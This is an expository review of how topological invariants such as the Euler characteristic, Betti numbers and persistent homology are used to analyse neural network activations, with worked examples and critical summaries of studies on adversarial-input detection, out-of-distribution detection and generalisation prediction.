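# Euler Characteristics and Other Topological Invariants of Neural Network Activations

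## Activations, complexes and the Euler characteristic

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a guess at what the image shows, by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron's activation is its value for a given input. Topology is the study of the features of a shape that survive bending and stretching, such as how many pieces and holes it has. Researchers apply topology to neural networks by building a graph, or a higher-dimensional relative of one, from the activations and counting its pieces and holes. The simplest of these counts is the Euler characteristic, a single whole number. *An Invitation to the Euler Characteristic Transform* (Munch, 2023) traces it to an unpublished 1537 manuscript by Francesco Maurolico and to Leonhard Euler's more general version of 1758.

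Even a small network produces too many activations for anyone to read one by one. Researchers might instead use a number that depends on the activations' topology to learn how the network distinguishes different kinds of input.

### A small digit classifier

*Magnitude homology and Euler characteristics of directed acyclic graphs* (Huntsman, 2026) analyses a network that makes a convenient example. It classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as 0 to 9. The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), so its neurons are arranged in layers and each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. It has 784 input neurons, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, then three hidden layers of 128 neurons each, and ten output neurons, one per digit. In total, it has 1,178 neurons and 134,400 connections.

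Each connection has a weight. To get its activation, a neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the result through an activation function. In this network the hidden layers use ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero:

a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

For a neuron with weights 2 and −3 and bias 0.1, inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Swapping the inputs gives 0.4 − 1.5 + 0.1 = −1.0, which ReLU changes to 0. On any one image, a large share of the hidden neurons may have an activation of exactly zero, and which ones do changes from image to image.

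The weights start out random. A training algorithm then feeds the network labelled examples in batches and adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error (Rieck 2024, *Topology meets Machine Learning*). After training, the predicted class is the digit whose output neuron has the largest value. A confusion matrix shows where the predictions go wrong. It has a row for each true digit and a column for each predicted digit, so all the images of a 4 that the network classified as a 9 belong to one cell. Huntsman arranges his results in the same grid so that each cell can have its own topological measurement.

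### From graphs to simplicial complexes

A graph is a set of points and edges that join some pairs of them. In a directed graph, each edge has a direction and is usually called an arc. The MLP is a directed graph whose points are the neurons and whose arcs are the connections, which all run from input to output. But every MLP with the same layer widths has the same graph, trained or untrained, so the graph alone contains no information about digits. It can differ between these networks, or between classes, only if it is built using weights or activations.

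An edge relates only two points. Relating larger groups requires a simplicial complex, which is a collection of points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts, all called simplices. The dimension of a simplex is one less than its number of points, so an edge has dimension 1 and a triangle has dimension 2. The only rule is that a complex must contain every face of each of its simplices. If it contains the triangle abc, it must also contain the edges ab, bc and ac and the points a, b and c. A complex can contain the three edges with or without the triangle, and most of what follows depends on whether the triangle is included. An ordinary graph is a complex with only points and edges.

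Betti numbers count the independent holes of a complex in each dimension. β₀ counts connected pieces, β₁ counts unfilled loops, and β₂ counts enclosed hollows, like the inside of a ball. They can be computed with linear algebra, and the calculation is short under the convention used in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020), where two copies of anything cancel. The boundary of the edge ab is a + b, so adding the boundaries of ab, bc and ca gives each point twice, and the total is zero. Edges whose boundaries cancel like this form a cycle, which counts as a hole unless it is the boundary of triangles in the complex. The cycle ab + bc + ca is therefore a hole in the hollow triangle, where β₁ = 1, but not in the filled triangle, where β₁ = 0.

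The Euler characteristic, written χ, can be defined as a count of simplices with alternating signs (points minus edges plus triangles minus tetrahedra, and so on) or as the alternating sum of the Betti numbers, β₀ − β₁ + β₂ − … . The two definitions always agree. Three small shapes illustrate both definitions.

| Shape | Points − edges + triangles | β₀ − β₁ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow triangle | 3 − 3 + 0 | 1 − 1 | 0 |
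| Filled triangle | 3 − 3 + 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Two separate points | 2 − 0 + 0 | 2 − 0 | 2 |

This agreement is called the Euler–Poincaré formula, and building a complex one simplex at a time shows why it holds. A new edge either joins two pieces, which lowers β₀ by one, or connects two points of the same piece, which creates a loop and raises β₁ by one. Either way, β₀ − β₁ drops by one, as does the alternating count of simplices. A new triangle either fills a loop or seals off a hollow, and χ rises by one in both cases. In every dimension, a new simplex changes the alternating count and the alternating sum of Betti numbers by the same amount.

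Some authors subtract one from the Euler characteristic and call the result the reduced Euler characteristic. It is 0 for a single point, and Huntsman sets it to −1 for an empty complex.

### What the number keeps and what it loses

The Euler characteristic is a topological invariant, so renaming the points or stretching or bending the space doesn't change it. Invariance to renaming is important for networks because the order of neurons within a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes, so any resulting change in a summary of the activations would reflect only how the neurons are numbered.

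Two shapes also have the same χ whenever one can be continuously deformed into the other, even if the deformation squashes a solid region to a point. Such shapes are called homotopy equivalent. The filled triangle can shrink to a point, and both have χ = 1. Rieck's example is the surfaces of the five Platonic solids, which all have χ = 2 because each can be deformed into a sphere. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and an icosahedron has 12, 30 and 20, which gives 12 − 30 + 20 = 2.

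The converse is false, because spaces with different Betti numbers can have the same Euler characteristic. A circle has Betti numbers (1,1), so χ = 1 − 1 = 0. A hollow torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, has (1,2,1) for one piece, one loop around the ring and another around the tube, and the hollow inside, so χ = 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Two separate points and a hollow sphere both have χ = 2. If the points of a complex represent images of one digit, χ = 2 could mean that the class has split in two or that it forms a shell around something else. Naitzat and colleagues avoid this kind of cancellation by adding the Betti numbers without the signs, which gives 2 for the circle and 4 for the torus.

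In a graph without filled triangles or higher-dimensional simplices, χ is the number of points minus the number of edges, so it depends only on those counts and not on how the points are connected. To capture the connections, one must either fill in triangles and larger simplices by some rule or change the definition. Huntsman changes the definition, using a version for directed graphs that depends on how paths run from one neuron to another.

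### Persistent homology on four points

Activations are real numbers, so they can give a distance between two neurons or two images, but they don't determine whether the two should be joined. To build a complex from these distances, one usually picks a threshold, joins every pair of points at most that far apart, and fills in every triangle, tetrahedron or larger simplex whose edges are all present. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex. It depends heavily on the threshold, and there is seldom a good reason to prefer one value to another. Persistent homology avoids this choice by increasing the threshold from zero and recording when each hole appears and disappears.

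The four corners of a 3-by-4 rectangle are enough to illustrate this. The distances between them are 3 along the short sides, 4 along the long sides and 5 along the diagonals.

| Threshold | What is present | β₀ | β₁ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 up to 3 | four separate points | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 up to 4 | two short sides | 2 | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| 4 up to 5 | all four sides | 1 | 1 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| 5 and above | both diagonals, four triangles, one tetrahedron | 1 | 0 | 4 − 6 + 4 − 1 = 1 |

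Persistent homology turns the table into a list of intervals, one for each piece or loop, running from its birth to its death. Four pieces are born at 0. Two of them die at 3 by merging into a neighbour, a third dies at 4, and the last never dies. One loop is born at 4 and dies at 5, when the diagonals are added and everything fills in. This list is called a barcode. A persistence diagram plots each interval as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other.

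The lengths of the intervals carry information that Betti numbers at one threshold do not. With the four corners of a 1-by-10 rectangle, the loop would last only from 10 to about 10.05, and most people would attribute it to noise. By convention, researchers treat long intervals as features of the underlying shape and short ones as accidents of the sample. Naitzat and colleagues illustrate this with ten points in the plane whose barcode has one long interval for a piece and one for a loop, as a circle's would. Deciding how long an interval must be to count is a matter of judgement, and four points are too few to conclude that the underlying shape is a ring.

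This construction does not require actual distances. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) describes it for graphs with weighted edges, treating a missing edge as an infinite distance. With graphs, it is common to reverse the order and add the heaviest edges first.

### One number per threshold

The last column of the rectangle's table, read downwards, is 4, 2, 0, 1. These values, as a function of the threshold, form the Euler characteristic curve. Computing the curve takes no linear algebra, because each simplex contributes +1 or −1, depending on its dimension, at the threshold where it enters, and the curve is the running total. Dłotko and Gurnari (2022), in *Euler Characteristic Curves and Profiles*, build their algorithms on listing these contributions, sorting them by threshold and adding them up.

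Any parameter that makes the complex grow can serve as the threshold. Munch sweeps a line across a picture of a fern leaf and tracks the Euler characteristic of the part already covered. The curve ends at −197 because the complete leaf has few pieces but many holes.

The curve is a weaker summary than the barcode. At threshold 4, two edges enter the rectangle, one joining the two remaining pieces and the other closing the loop. The curve drops by 2, as it would if each edge had joined two pieces. The curve also does not track individual holes across thresholds. It is still reasonably stable under small changes to the barcode. Dłotko and Gurnari prove that the area between two curves is at most twice the total shift in births and deaths needed to match the corresponding persistence diagrams.

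The Euler characteristic curve gives up detail but is faster to compute. Hacquard and Lebovici (2023), in *Euler Characteristic Tools for Topological Data Analysis*, report that computing the curve takes linear time in the number of simplices, whereas persistence diagrams typically take as long as multiplying matrices of that size. For Betti numbers, Naitzat and colleagues cite an amount of computation that grows roughly as the 2.38th power of the number of simplices. On that estimate, ten times as many simplices means ten times the work for the curve and about 240 times the work for the Betti numbers. Despite the loss of detail, Hacquard and Lebovici found that Euler characteristics taken over several thresholds at once typically beat features from persistence diagrams on graph data when fed to strong classifiers such as random forests. The raw Euler characteristics did worse with linear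 classifiers or without labels.

A computation that is linear in the number of simplices can still be slow, because the Vietoris–Rips complex on n points contains 2ⁿ − 1 simplices once every pair of points is joined. For a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, that number has 39 digits. Röell and Rieck (2023), in *Differentiable Euler Characteristic Transforms for Shape Classification*, use only the points and edges of a graph. They compute a separate curve for each point and each edge in parallel, then subtract the sum of the edge curves from the sum of the point curves. Another option is to stop at triangles, which leaves at most 349,632 simplices for those 128 neurons but changes the answer. In the rectangle example, the final value becomes 4 − 6 + 4 = 2 instead of 1, because the missing tetrahedron leaves a hollow that the full complex does not have. Euler characteristics from different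 studies are comparable only if the studies stopped at the same dimension.

### Neurons as points, inputs as points

So far the points could have been anything. With activations there are two natural choices, and they lead to different objects. Suppose that a network with three neurons, u, v and w, processes four images:

| | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
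| Image 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Image 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each column lists one neuron's four activations. Comparing these lists gives an activation graph, whose points are the neurons. Ballester and colleagues describe an influential 2019 version by Corneanu and colleagues, in which the distance between two neurons is one minus the absolute value of their correlation. Here u and v have correlation 1, and w has correlation −1 with both, so all the distances are 0. The three neurons therefore form a filled triangle, with one piece and χ = 1.

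Each row lists three numbers for one image, so each image is a point in three-dimensional space. These points, one per input, form a point cloud, which Naitzat and colleagues study one class and one layer at a time. Images 1 and 2 coincide, as do images 3 and 4, and the two pairs are about 3.7 apart. At any threshold below that distance there are two pieces, and χ = 4 − 2 = 2.

Both answers are correct. The neurons behave as one coordinated group, the images fall into two groups, and neither fact can be determined from the object used to find the other.

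An activation graph is suited to studying a network's internal organisation, such as which neurons act together, whether the grouping shifts during training, and whether it differs between networks. Corneanu and colleagues used theirs to study how well a network performs on images outside its training set. One can also test whether the organisation depends on the digit by feeding in only the images from one class or from one cell of the confusion matrix. The graph cannot show whether the 4s lie apart from the 9s in the last hidden layer, because each correlation pools all the images into one number.

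Point clouds show whether a class forms one piece or several, whether it has holes, and how this changes from layer to layer, but they don't describe individual neurons. Rotating the 128-dimensional space of a hidden layer preserves every distance between images, and therefore every Betti number, even though each new coordinate is a mixture of all the old neurons.

The two objects also differ in what sets their size. The architecture fixes the number of neurons to choose from, while a point cloud has one point for each input image. The number of images varies greatly between cells of a confusion matrix, since a good classifier reads many 4s correctly and mistakes only a handful for 9s. More points can produce more pieces and more loops regardless of what the network is doing, so comparing cells requires either samples of equal size or a null model, which is a randomised version of the data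 that keeps the number of points but destroys the other structure.

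## Building graphs of neurons and testing whether they carry class information

To graph a network's response to a single image, researchers keep the network's own connections and weight each one by the strength of the signal it carries. To graph its behaviour over many images, they ignore the connections and join neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Either kind of graph can differ between classes. However, topological invariants ignore which neuron is which, so if a method keeps track of this, the difference it finds may not be topological.

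### One graph for each image

Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, built graphs from single images to detect inputs designed to fool a network. Two years later, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, used the same construction to study classes. Once the network has processed an image, each connection becomes an edge with strength

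|weight × activation|

where the activation is that of the neuron at which the connection starts. The absolute value is there because a strongly negative signal can affect the next layer as much as a strongly positive one. Edges then enter the graph from strongest to weakest, and each neuron enters with its first edge.

For example, the neuron from the previous section, here called u, has weights 2 and −3 and inputs p = 0.5 and q = 0.2. Its activation is 0.5, and its incoming edges have strengths |2 × 0.5| = 1.0 and |−3 × 0.2| = 0.6. A second hidden neuron, v, receives the same inputs with weights 1 and 4 and no bias, so its activation is 1.3 and its incoming edges have strengths 0.5 and 0.8. An output neuron, y, receives u with weight 1.4 and v with weight −1, so its incoming edges have strengths 0.7 and 1.3.

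| Edge added | Strength | Pieces | Loops | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v–y | 1.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p–u | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| q–v | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| u–y | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| q–u | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| p–v | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The piece made of p and u appears at 1.0 and disappears at 0.7, when the edge u–y joins it to the older piece, so its lifetime is 0.3. The piece that began with v and y lasts to the end. Both papers use only the pieces. Gebhart and Schrater found that loops helped little in detecting altered images, probably because nothing fills them in and nearly all of them last to the end.

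With ReLU, an inactive neuron has an activation of 0, so all its outgoing edges have strength 0, and Gebhart and Schrater leave them out. A pixel with value 0 likewise contributes no edges. The graph's size and the set of neurons in it therefore change from image to image.

### Reading the class from the edges

To test whether these graphs carry class information, Gebhart and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images with the same format and also ten classes. Each network had two convolutional layers, in which each neuron connects only to a small patch of the previous layer, followed by two fully connected layers. One version used ReLU and the other used sigmoid, which maps any value to between 0 and 1.

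For each image, they listed the edges in its persistent subgraphs, their name for the pieces that persistent homology identified. They turned this list into a row of numbers with one position for every edge. An absent edge gets 0, and a present edge gets its strength multiplied by the lifetime of its piece. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns boundaries between classes, on these rows alone.

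They also made adversarial images, which are altered so slightly that a person still sees the original class but the network gives the wrong answer. The network's accuracy on these images was 0% by construction. The last column shows how often the support vector machine, trained only on unaltered images, identified the true class of 2,000 adversarial images.

| Data and network | Subgraph classifier | Network itself | True class recovered |
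|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 89.3% | 97.6% | 70.3% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 89.1% | 88.8% | 83.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ReLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sigmoid | 80.0% | 80.2% | 73.3% |

The subgraph classifier fell 8.3 points short of the ReLU network on MNIST and came within a point of the network in the other three cases. Gebhart and colleagues did no tuning, so a better classifier might score higher. They also checked the edges that adversarial images added to the graph. These edges didn't resemble the ones that normal images of the target class produce, as they should have if the attack worked by imitating that class. They conclude that the attacks leave most of the original class structure in place and alter its effects in later layers.

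The persistent subgraphs clearly contain class information, but this doesn't mean a topological invariant does. The classifier's input records exactly which edges are present. Randomly renumbering the neurons, differently for each image, would leave every topological invariant unchanged, but it would scramble the rows of numbers the classifier uses, and its accuracy would probably collapse. Gebhart and Schrater noticed in 2017 that two images can have similar persistence diagrams even though completely different parts of the network produced them, which is why they chose to work with the subgraphs.

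There is also a less interesting explanation for the classifier's success. The graph includes the input neurons, and a pixel with value 0 has no edges, so the list of edges contains a rough outline of the digit. This could explain much of the recovery from adversarial images too, since an adversarial 4 looks almost the same as the original and should share most of its strong edges in the first layer. Edges into the output neurons could contain information about the network's own answer, although the recovery results show that the classifier doesn't just copy that answer.

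Gebhart and colleagues compare their classifier only with the network itself. A support vector machine trained on the raw activations would show how much the subgraphs add. Without that baseline, 89.3% could mean that persistent homology finds the important parts of the network, or that it discards little of the information already in the activations.

### Detecting altered images by counting edges

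The number of edges in a graph doesn't depend on which neuron is which, and it was the basis of the best detector in Gebhart and Schrater's 2017 paper. They altered each of 50 MNIST digits towards each of the nine other classes and mixed the resulting 450 adversarial images with 450 normal ones. To keep the computation manageable, they used only the strongest 1% of edges in each layer. They then discarded short-lived pieces and flagged an image if the remaining subgraph had unusually many edges compared with the subgraphs of the training images.

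The edge-counting method classified 96.9% of the images correctly, and 98.4% when the attack made larger changes. Methods that compared the neurons in the subgraph with those typical of each digit reached at most 88.5% and 93.8%, respectively.

The result depends on the minimum lifetime required to keep a piece, which worked best at 0.1. At 0.05, accuracy against the weaker attack fell to 81.6%, and above 0.1 the normal images had no edges left. Gebhart and Schrater tried these values on the same 900 images, so some of the 96.9% comes from picking the best value after seeing the results. The difference in size still seems real, because in the 2019 experiments 80% to 100% of adversarial images, depending on the network, produced more edges than the originals.

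This problem also affects more elaborate summaries of the same graphs. Without triangles, the Euler characteristic depends only on the numbers of points and edges, so a difference in χ between normal and adversarial images would not be evidence that their connections form different patterns. Huntsman later avoided the problem by building graphs of fixed size.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

In *Topological Uncertainty*, Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021) use the same edge strengths but discard the neurons' identities. They make a separate graph for each pair of neighbouring layers and find its maximum spanning tree, the set of edges with the largest total strength that connects all the neurons without forming a loop. If we add edges from strongest to weakest, the tree consists of those that join two separate pieces. In the small example above, the tree for the first pair of layers has strengths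 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and the tree for the second has 1.3 and 0.7.

They sort these strengths into a list. The distance between two images' lists is the root mean square of the differences between values of the same rank. The topological uncertainty of an image is the average distance, over all layers, between its lists and the average lists of the training images that the network assigned to the same class. A high value means the image activates the network in an unusual way.

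Sorting removes any information about which neuron is which. The size of the graph can't explain the results either, because the tree always has one edge fewer than the number of neurons, which gives 911 edges for every image when there are 784 pixels and 128 hidden neurons. The overall strength of the signal still matters, because doubling an image's brightness doubles every edge weight in the first layer without changing the pattern of connections.

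One of their experiments comes close to testing for class information. They trained 45 networks, each to tell apart a different pair of MNIST digits. They then took 200 new images of one pair, ignored the labels, and ranked all 45 networks by their average topological uncertainty on those images. The five networks with the lowest uncertainty were on average 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. On Fashion-MNIST, the difference was 12.6 points. Ranking the networks by confidence, the probability a network gives to its chosen class, produced differences of only 6.6 and 4.7 points. The sorted strengths thus help distinguish classes a network has learned from classes it hasn't, though this could be due to overall signal strength alone. Lacombe and colleagues don't test whether the sorted strengths can tell ten known classes apart.

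They also tested whether topological uncertainty could detect images from a different dataset. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each score below is the probability, in percent, that the method ranks an unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a familiar one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Unfamiliar images | Confidence | Topological uncertainty |
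|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 58.3 | 94.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.9 | 86.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.2 | 88.2 |
| Uniform noise | 31.8 | 80.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 27.6 | 65.8 |
| DTD (textures) | 32.6 | 57.3 |

Topological uncertainty scores higher than confidence in every row, but confidence is a weak baseline here. A score below 50 means that the network was usually more confident about the unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. Reversing the confidence score would give 72.4 for house numbers and 67.4 for textures, both better than topological uncertainty. But nobody would know in advance when to reverse it, so topological uncertainty is still more useful in practice. Topological uncertainty did worst on the other collections of photographs, which are the most similar to the training images.

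In *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (November 2025), Yeh and Yang apply the idea to Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. They draw 30 sets of weights from these distributions, compute an image's sorted edge strengths for each set, and measure how much the lists vary. They repeat this for many images from two datasets, then use a permutation test to check whether the values differ between the datasets. The test repeatedly shuffles the values between the two groups, and the p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which the groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

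Yeh and Yang trained networks with layers of 784, 64, 16 and 10 neurons on SVHN, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and tested each one on all three datasets and CIFAR-10, converting all images to small greyscale ones. In the nine comparisons with a different dataset, the p-values ranged from 0.001 to 0.026, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the three comparisons with new images from the training dataset, they were 0.976, 0.946 and 0.053, so new Fashion-MNIST images were nearly flagged as coming from a different dataset. The paper's text lists CIFAR-10 against SVHN as a failure, although its table gives a p-value of 0.026. The SVHN network also classified images poorly, with an accuracy of 70.36%.

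These results are about whole datasets. A small difference between two collections can give a very low p-value if there are enough images, even when nobody could classify a single image reliably. Yeh and Yang don't compare their test with any other detector, so it isn't clear whether the graphs are needed. They justify counting only pieces by saying that a graph between two layers cannot contain a loop, which is wrong. In the small example, the edges p–u, q–u, q–v and p–v form a loop. The mistake doesn't affect their calculations, but it means they left out part of the topology.

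### Correlation graphs and generalisation

The graphs so far are all built from the network's wiring. Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, build theirs from the correlations between neurons. They wanted to predict the generalisation gap (the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data) without using any new data.

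They pass the training images through the network and record every neuron's activation for each image. In convolutional layers, they average the output of each filter and treat the filter as one neuron. They then compute the correlation between every pair of neurons and build a Vietoris–Rips complex that joins the most strongly correlated pairs first. Two neurons can be joined even if no path in the network connects them.

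Persistent homology gives the birth and death of each loop in this complex. Corneanu and colleagues reduce this list to two numbers, the average life and the average midlife. A loop's life is its death minus its birth, and its midlife is their midpoint. The loop in the rectangle from the previous section, born at 4 and filled in at 5, has a life of 1 and a midlife of 4.5. They predict the gap as a linear function of the two averages, with coefficients fitted to networks whose gap is known.

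Across several architectures and three kinds of task (recognising objects, recognising facial movements and labelling the parts of a scene), the gap had a mean correlation of −0.76 with average life and 0.82 with average midlife. Networks that generalised well tended to have loops that formed earlier and lasted longer. When Corneanu and colleagues predicted each trained network's performance from the others, the mean error was 8.45 percentage points for objects, 5.52 for facial movements and 4.60 for scenes.

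Predictions for a new dataset were less reliable. When they left out one object dataset and fitted the line to the rest, the average error ranged from 4.79 to 22.46 points, depending on the dataset and the architecture. An error of 22 points is too large for the method to replace a test set. Even the smaller errors are hard to judge, because the paper doesn't report the error from always guessing the average gap.

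Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, used R², which includes this comparison. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. They took 150 networks from a public competition on predicting generalisation, 96 trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 on SVHN, and fitted linear models to several summaries of their persistence diagrams.

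Their best models had an R² of 0.56 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on SVHN, ranking second in both tasks against the competition's three winning methods. Always Generalize, which checks how well a network performs on altered images, scored 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.89 on SVHN. Another winner, Interpex, scored 0.95 on SVHN but −0.05 on CIFAR-10. The correlation graphs were thus useful in both tasks, but Always Generalize, which uses no topology, was far better on CIFAR-10.

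The best summaries were the averages and standard deviations of births and deaths. Summaries that concentrate on the longest intervals did worse. So the many short intervals, usually dismissed as noise, helped prediction.

Ballester and colleagues also found that the average deaths clearly sort the networks by depth. Depth strongly influences the generalisation gap, so part of the high R² could come from detecting the number of layers, which is known without the graphs. Depth can't be the whole explanation, though, because among networks of the same depth, those with higher average deaths and lower standard deviations still had smaller gaps. The researchers suggest that late deaths reflect weaker correlations between neurons, and so more varied learned features. A model that used depth alone would show how much the graphs add, but the paper compares its method only with the competition winners.

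### Where the computation stops scaling

Finding when loops fill in requires triangles, and the number of possible triangles grows with the cube of the number of neurons, reaching about 4.5 billion for 3,000 neurons. Corneanu and colleagues give 10,000 nodes as a reasonable upper limit and stay below it partly by treating each convolutional filter as one node. For VGG16, a standard image network, the topological part of the calculation took 5 minutes and 15 seconds on one processor.

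Ballester and colleagues had to sample neurons to include individual ones from larger networks. They used 2,000 training images and drew 3,000 neurons at a time, favouring those that most often had the largest activation in the network. They repeated this 20 times for each network and combined the resulting summaries. In a modern network, such a sample can contain less than 1% of the neurons. Repeating the draw reduces random error but doesn't recover a loop that involves neurons the sampling rarely picks.

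### One correlation graph for each class

As a side experiment, Ballester and colleagues built a separate correlation graph for each class, using only the test images of that class. For the networks with the highest and lowest accuracies, most of the single-class persistence diagrams were similar to the diagram for all classes together. They take this as a sign that the method tolerates unbalanced data. The similarity also suggests that the diagrams contain little information about the class.

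Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, reached a different result with a more direct test. In neuroscience, a functional connectome is a map of which brain regions are active together. Their version for neural networks is a graph whose edges are the absolute correlations between hidden neurons. They trained 20 networks from different random starting weights and built one graph per class for each network, for a total of 200 graphs. They then sorted the graphs into ten clusters without using the class labels and checked whether graphs of the same class ended up together.

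They save computation by not filling in any triangles. Starting from the complete graph, they remove edges from weakest to strongest. Each removal either splits a piece in two or breaks a loop. They put the correlations of the edges that split pieces into one sorted list, and the correlations of those that break loops into another. For their MNIST networks, with 192 hidden neurons, the lists have 191 and 18,145 entries. They compare two graphs by comparing their sorted lists position by position, which takes about a second for graphs with thousands of neurons and millions of edges. In the same experiment, methods based on conventional persistence diagrams could handle only a few hundred neurons.

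They measure success by purity, the fraction of graphs that belong to the most common class in their cluster. The table shows results for networks trained without any technique to prevent overfitting. The middle column shows the best result from conventional persistence diagrams, and the last column shows the result of comparing the correlations neuron by neuron.

| Data | Sorted lists | Best conventional method | Neuron by neuron |
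|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Equal-sized random clusters would score about 0.2, not the 0.1 that Songdechakraiwut and Wu report, because the most common of ten classes will usually appear about four times in a random cluster of 20 graphs. The topological methods still score much higher, so the graphs carry class information even without neuron identities. Gebhart and colleagues could not establish this with their subgraph classifier.

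The neuron-by-neuron comparison was bound to fail because the 20 networks started from different random weights, so the fifth neuron in one has no particular relationship to the fifth neuron in another. The poor result shows why it is useful to compare networks in a way that doesn't depend on how neurons are labeled, but it gives little evidence about whether such a comparison needs topology.

In a separate experiment, Songdechakraiwut and Wu built one graph per network from all the images and tried to recover which of four training methods had produced each network. The sorted-list method achieved a purity between 0.78 and 0.88. Chance is higher with four groups than with ten, but the training method still seems easier to recover from these graphs than the class. This may partly explain why Ballester and colleagues saw so little difference between classes. A clustering algorithm can detect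 small but consistent differences that are hard to see in individual diagrams.

It remains unclear whether the class information lies in the pattern of pieces and loops. The two sorted lists together contain every correlation in the graph, so they could differ between two classes simply because one class produces stronger correlations overall. Clustering on the Euler characteristic curve alone could test this. Without triangles, χ at any threshold is the number of neurons minus the number of correlations above that threshold, so the curve contains the strengths of the correlations but not their arrangement. If this clustering gave the same purity, the division into pieces and loops would have added nothing. Songdechakraiwut and Wu do not include this test among the seven methods they compare.

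## Tracking the shape of each class from layer to layer

Studying how a network separates classes requires a point cloud from each layer in which every point is an image, unlike the graphs in the previous section, whose points were neurons. Each layer's cloud represents the same images, so comparing Betti numbers across layers shows whether a class that starts out in several pieces, or with holes in it, becomes simpler toward the output. Researchers disagree about whether this happens steadily, at least partly because they measure it differently.

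### Measuring one class at every layer

To track the shape of a class, one runs its images through the trained network and records their activation vectors at every layer. At each layer, one chooses a distance and a scale, builds the Vietoris–Rips complex and computes its Betti numbers. The same images pass through every layer, so the number of points can't explain a difference between layers, though it can explain a difference between classes with different numbers of images.

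A circle of radius 1 has one piece and one loop. Whether we can recover this shape from points spaced evenly around the circle depends on the scale and the number of samples.

| Threshold | 6 points | 12 points | 24 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 pieces, no loop | 12 pieces, no loop | 1 piece, 1 loop |
| 0.8 | 6 pieces, no loop | 1 piece, 1 loop | 1 piece, 1 loop |
| 1.8 | 1 piece, no loop | 1 piece, no loop | 1 piece, no loop |

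Six points sit 1.0 apart, so they aren't connected at a threshold of 0.8, while 24 points sit only 0.26 apart and are. At thresholds above about 1.73, triangles cover the middle of the circle and the loop disappears in all three cases. More samples widen the range of thresholds that give the right answer, but they don't show where that range is. Naitzat and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees the right answer if the sample is dense enough and the scale small enough. Both conditions depend on how sharply the underlying shape curves, which nobody knows for a class of photographs.

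Comparing layers is also difficult because each one stretches some regions and shrinks others. A distance threshold of 0.8 is much stricter in a layer whose activations are ten times larger. Naitzat and colleagues avoid this problem by linking each point to its k nearest neighbours and defining the distance between two points as the smallest number of links between them. Each link counts as one, regardless of its length.

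They chose k and the scale using simulated data whose Betti numbers they knew. They adjusted k until the number of pieces was correct, then adjusted the scale until the numbers of loops and hollows were also correct, and they kept both values for every layer. For their simplest data they used k = 14 and a scale of 2.5. Since the distances are whole numbers, this scale joins points up to two steps apart. A single Betti number took up to 30 minutes to compute, so they used only about a quarter as many points as they had trained on.

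Counting steps doesn't remove the effect of sample size. If a class has only 15 images, each image's 14 nearest neighbours are all the other images in the class, so the class appears as one connected piece at every layer, whatever its real shape. Many of the error cells in a good classifier's confusion matrix would contain that few images.

### Merging pieces and closing holes

Naitzat and colleagues believe they were the first to follow the Betti numbers of a class through a network. They ran more than 10,000 experiments, mostly on simulated pairs of classes with tangled shapes. In one pair, nine disks sit in the holes of a larger disk, and in another, nine rings of one class interlock with nine rings of the other. For the simulated data, they used only networks that classified all the training data correctly and misclassified about 0.01% of new points.

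Each class nearly always ended up as a single piece without holes. This is not very surprising, because the last step of these networks is a linear classifier, so a near-perfect network has to move each class to its own side of a flat boundary. How the shape of each class changes across the layers is more interesting.

Their smallest example uses five red disks in a green square and a ReLU network with three neurons per layer. The number of red pieces after layers 2 to 8 is 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Two disks have merged by layer 3, nothing merges in layers 4 and 5, and the remaining pieces merge in layers 6 and 7.

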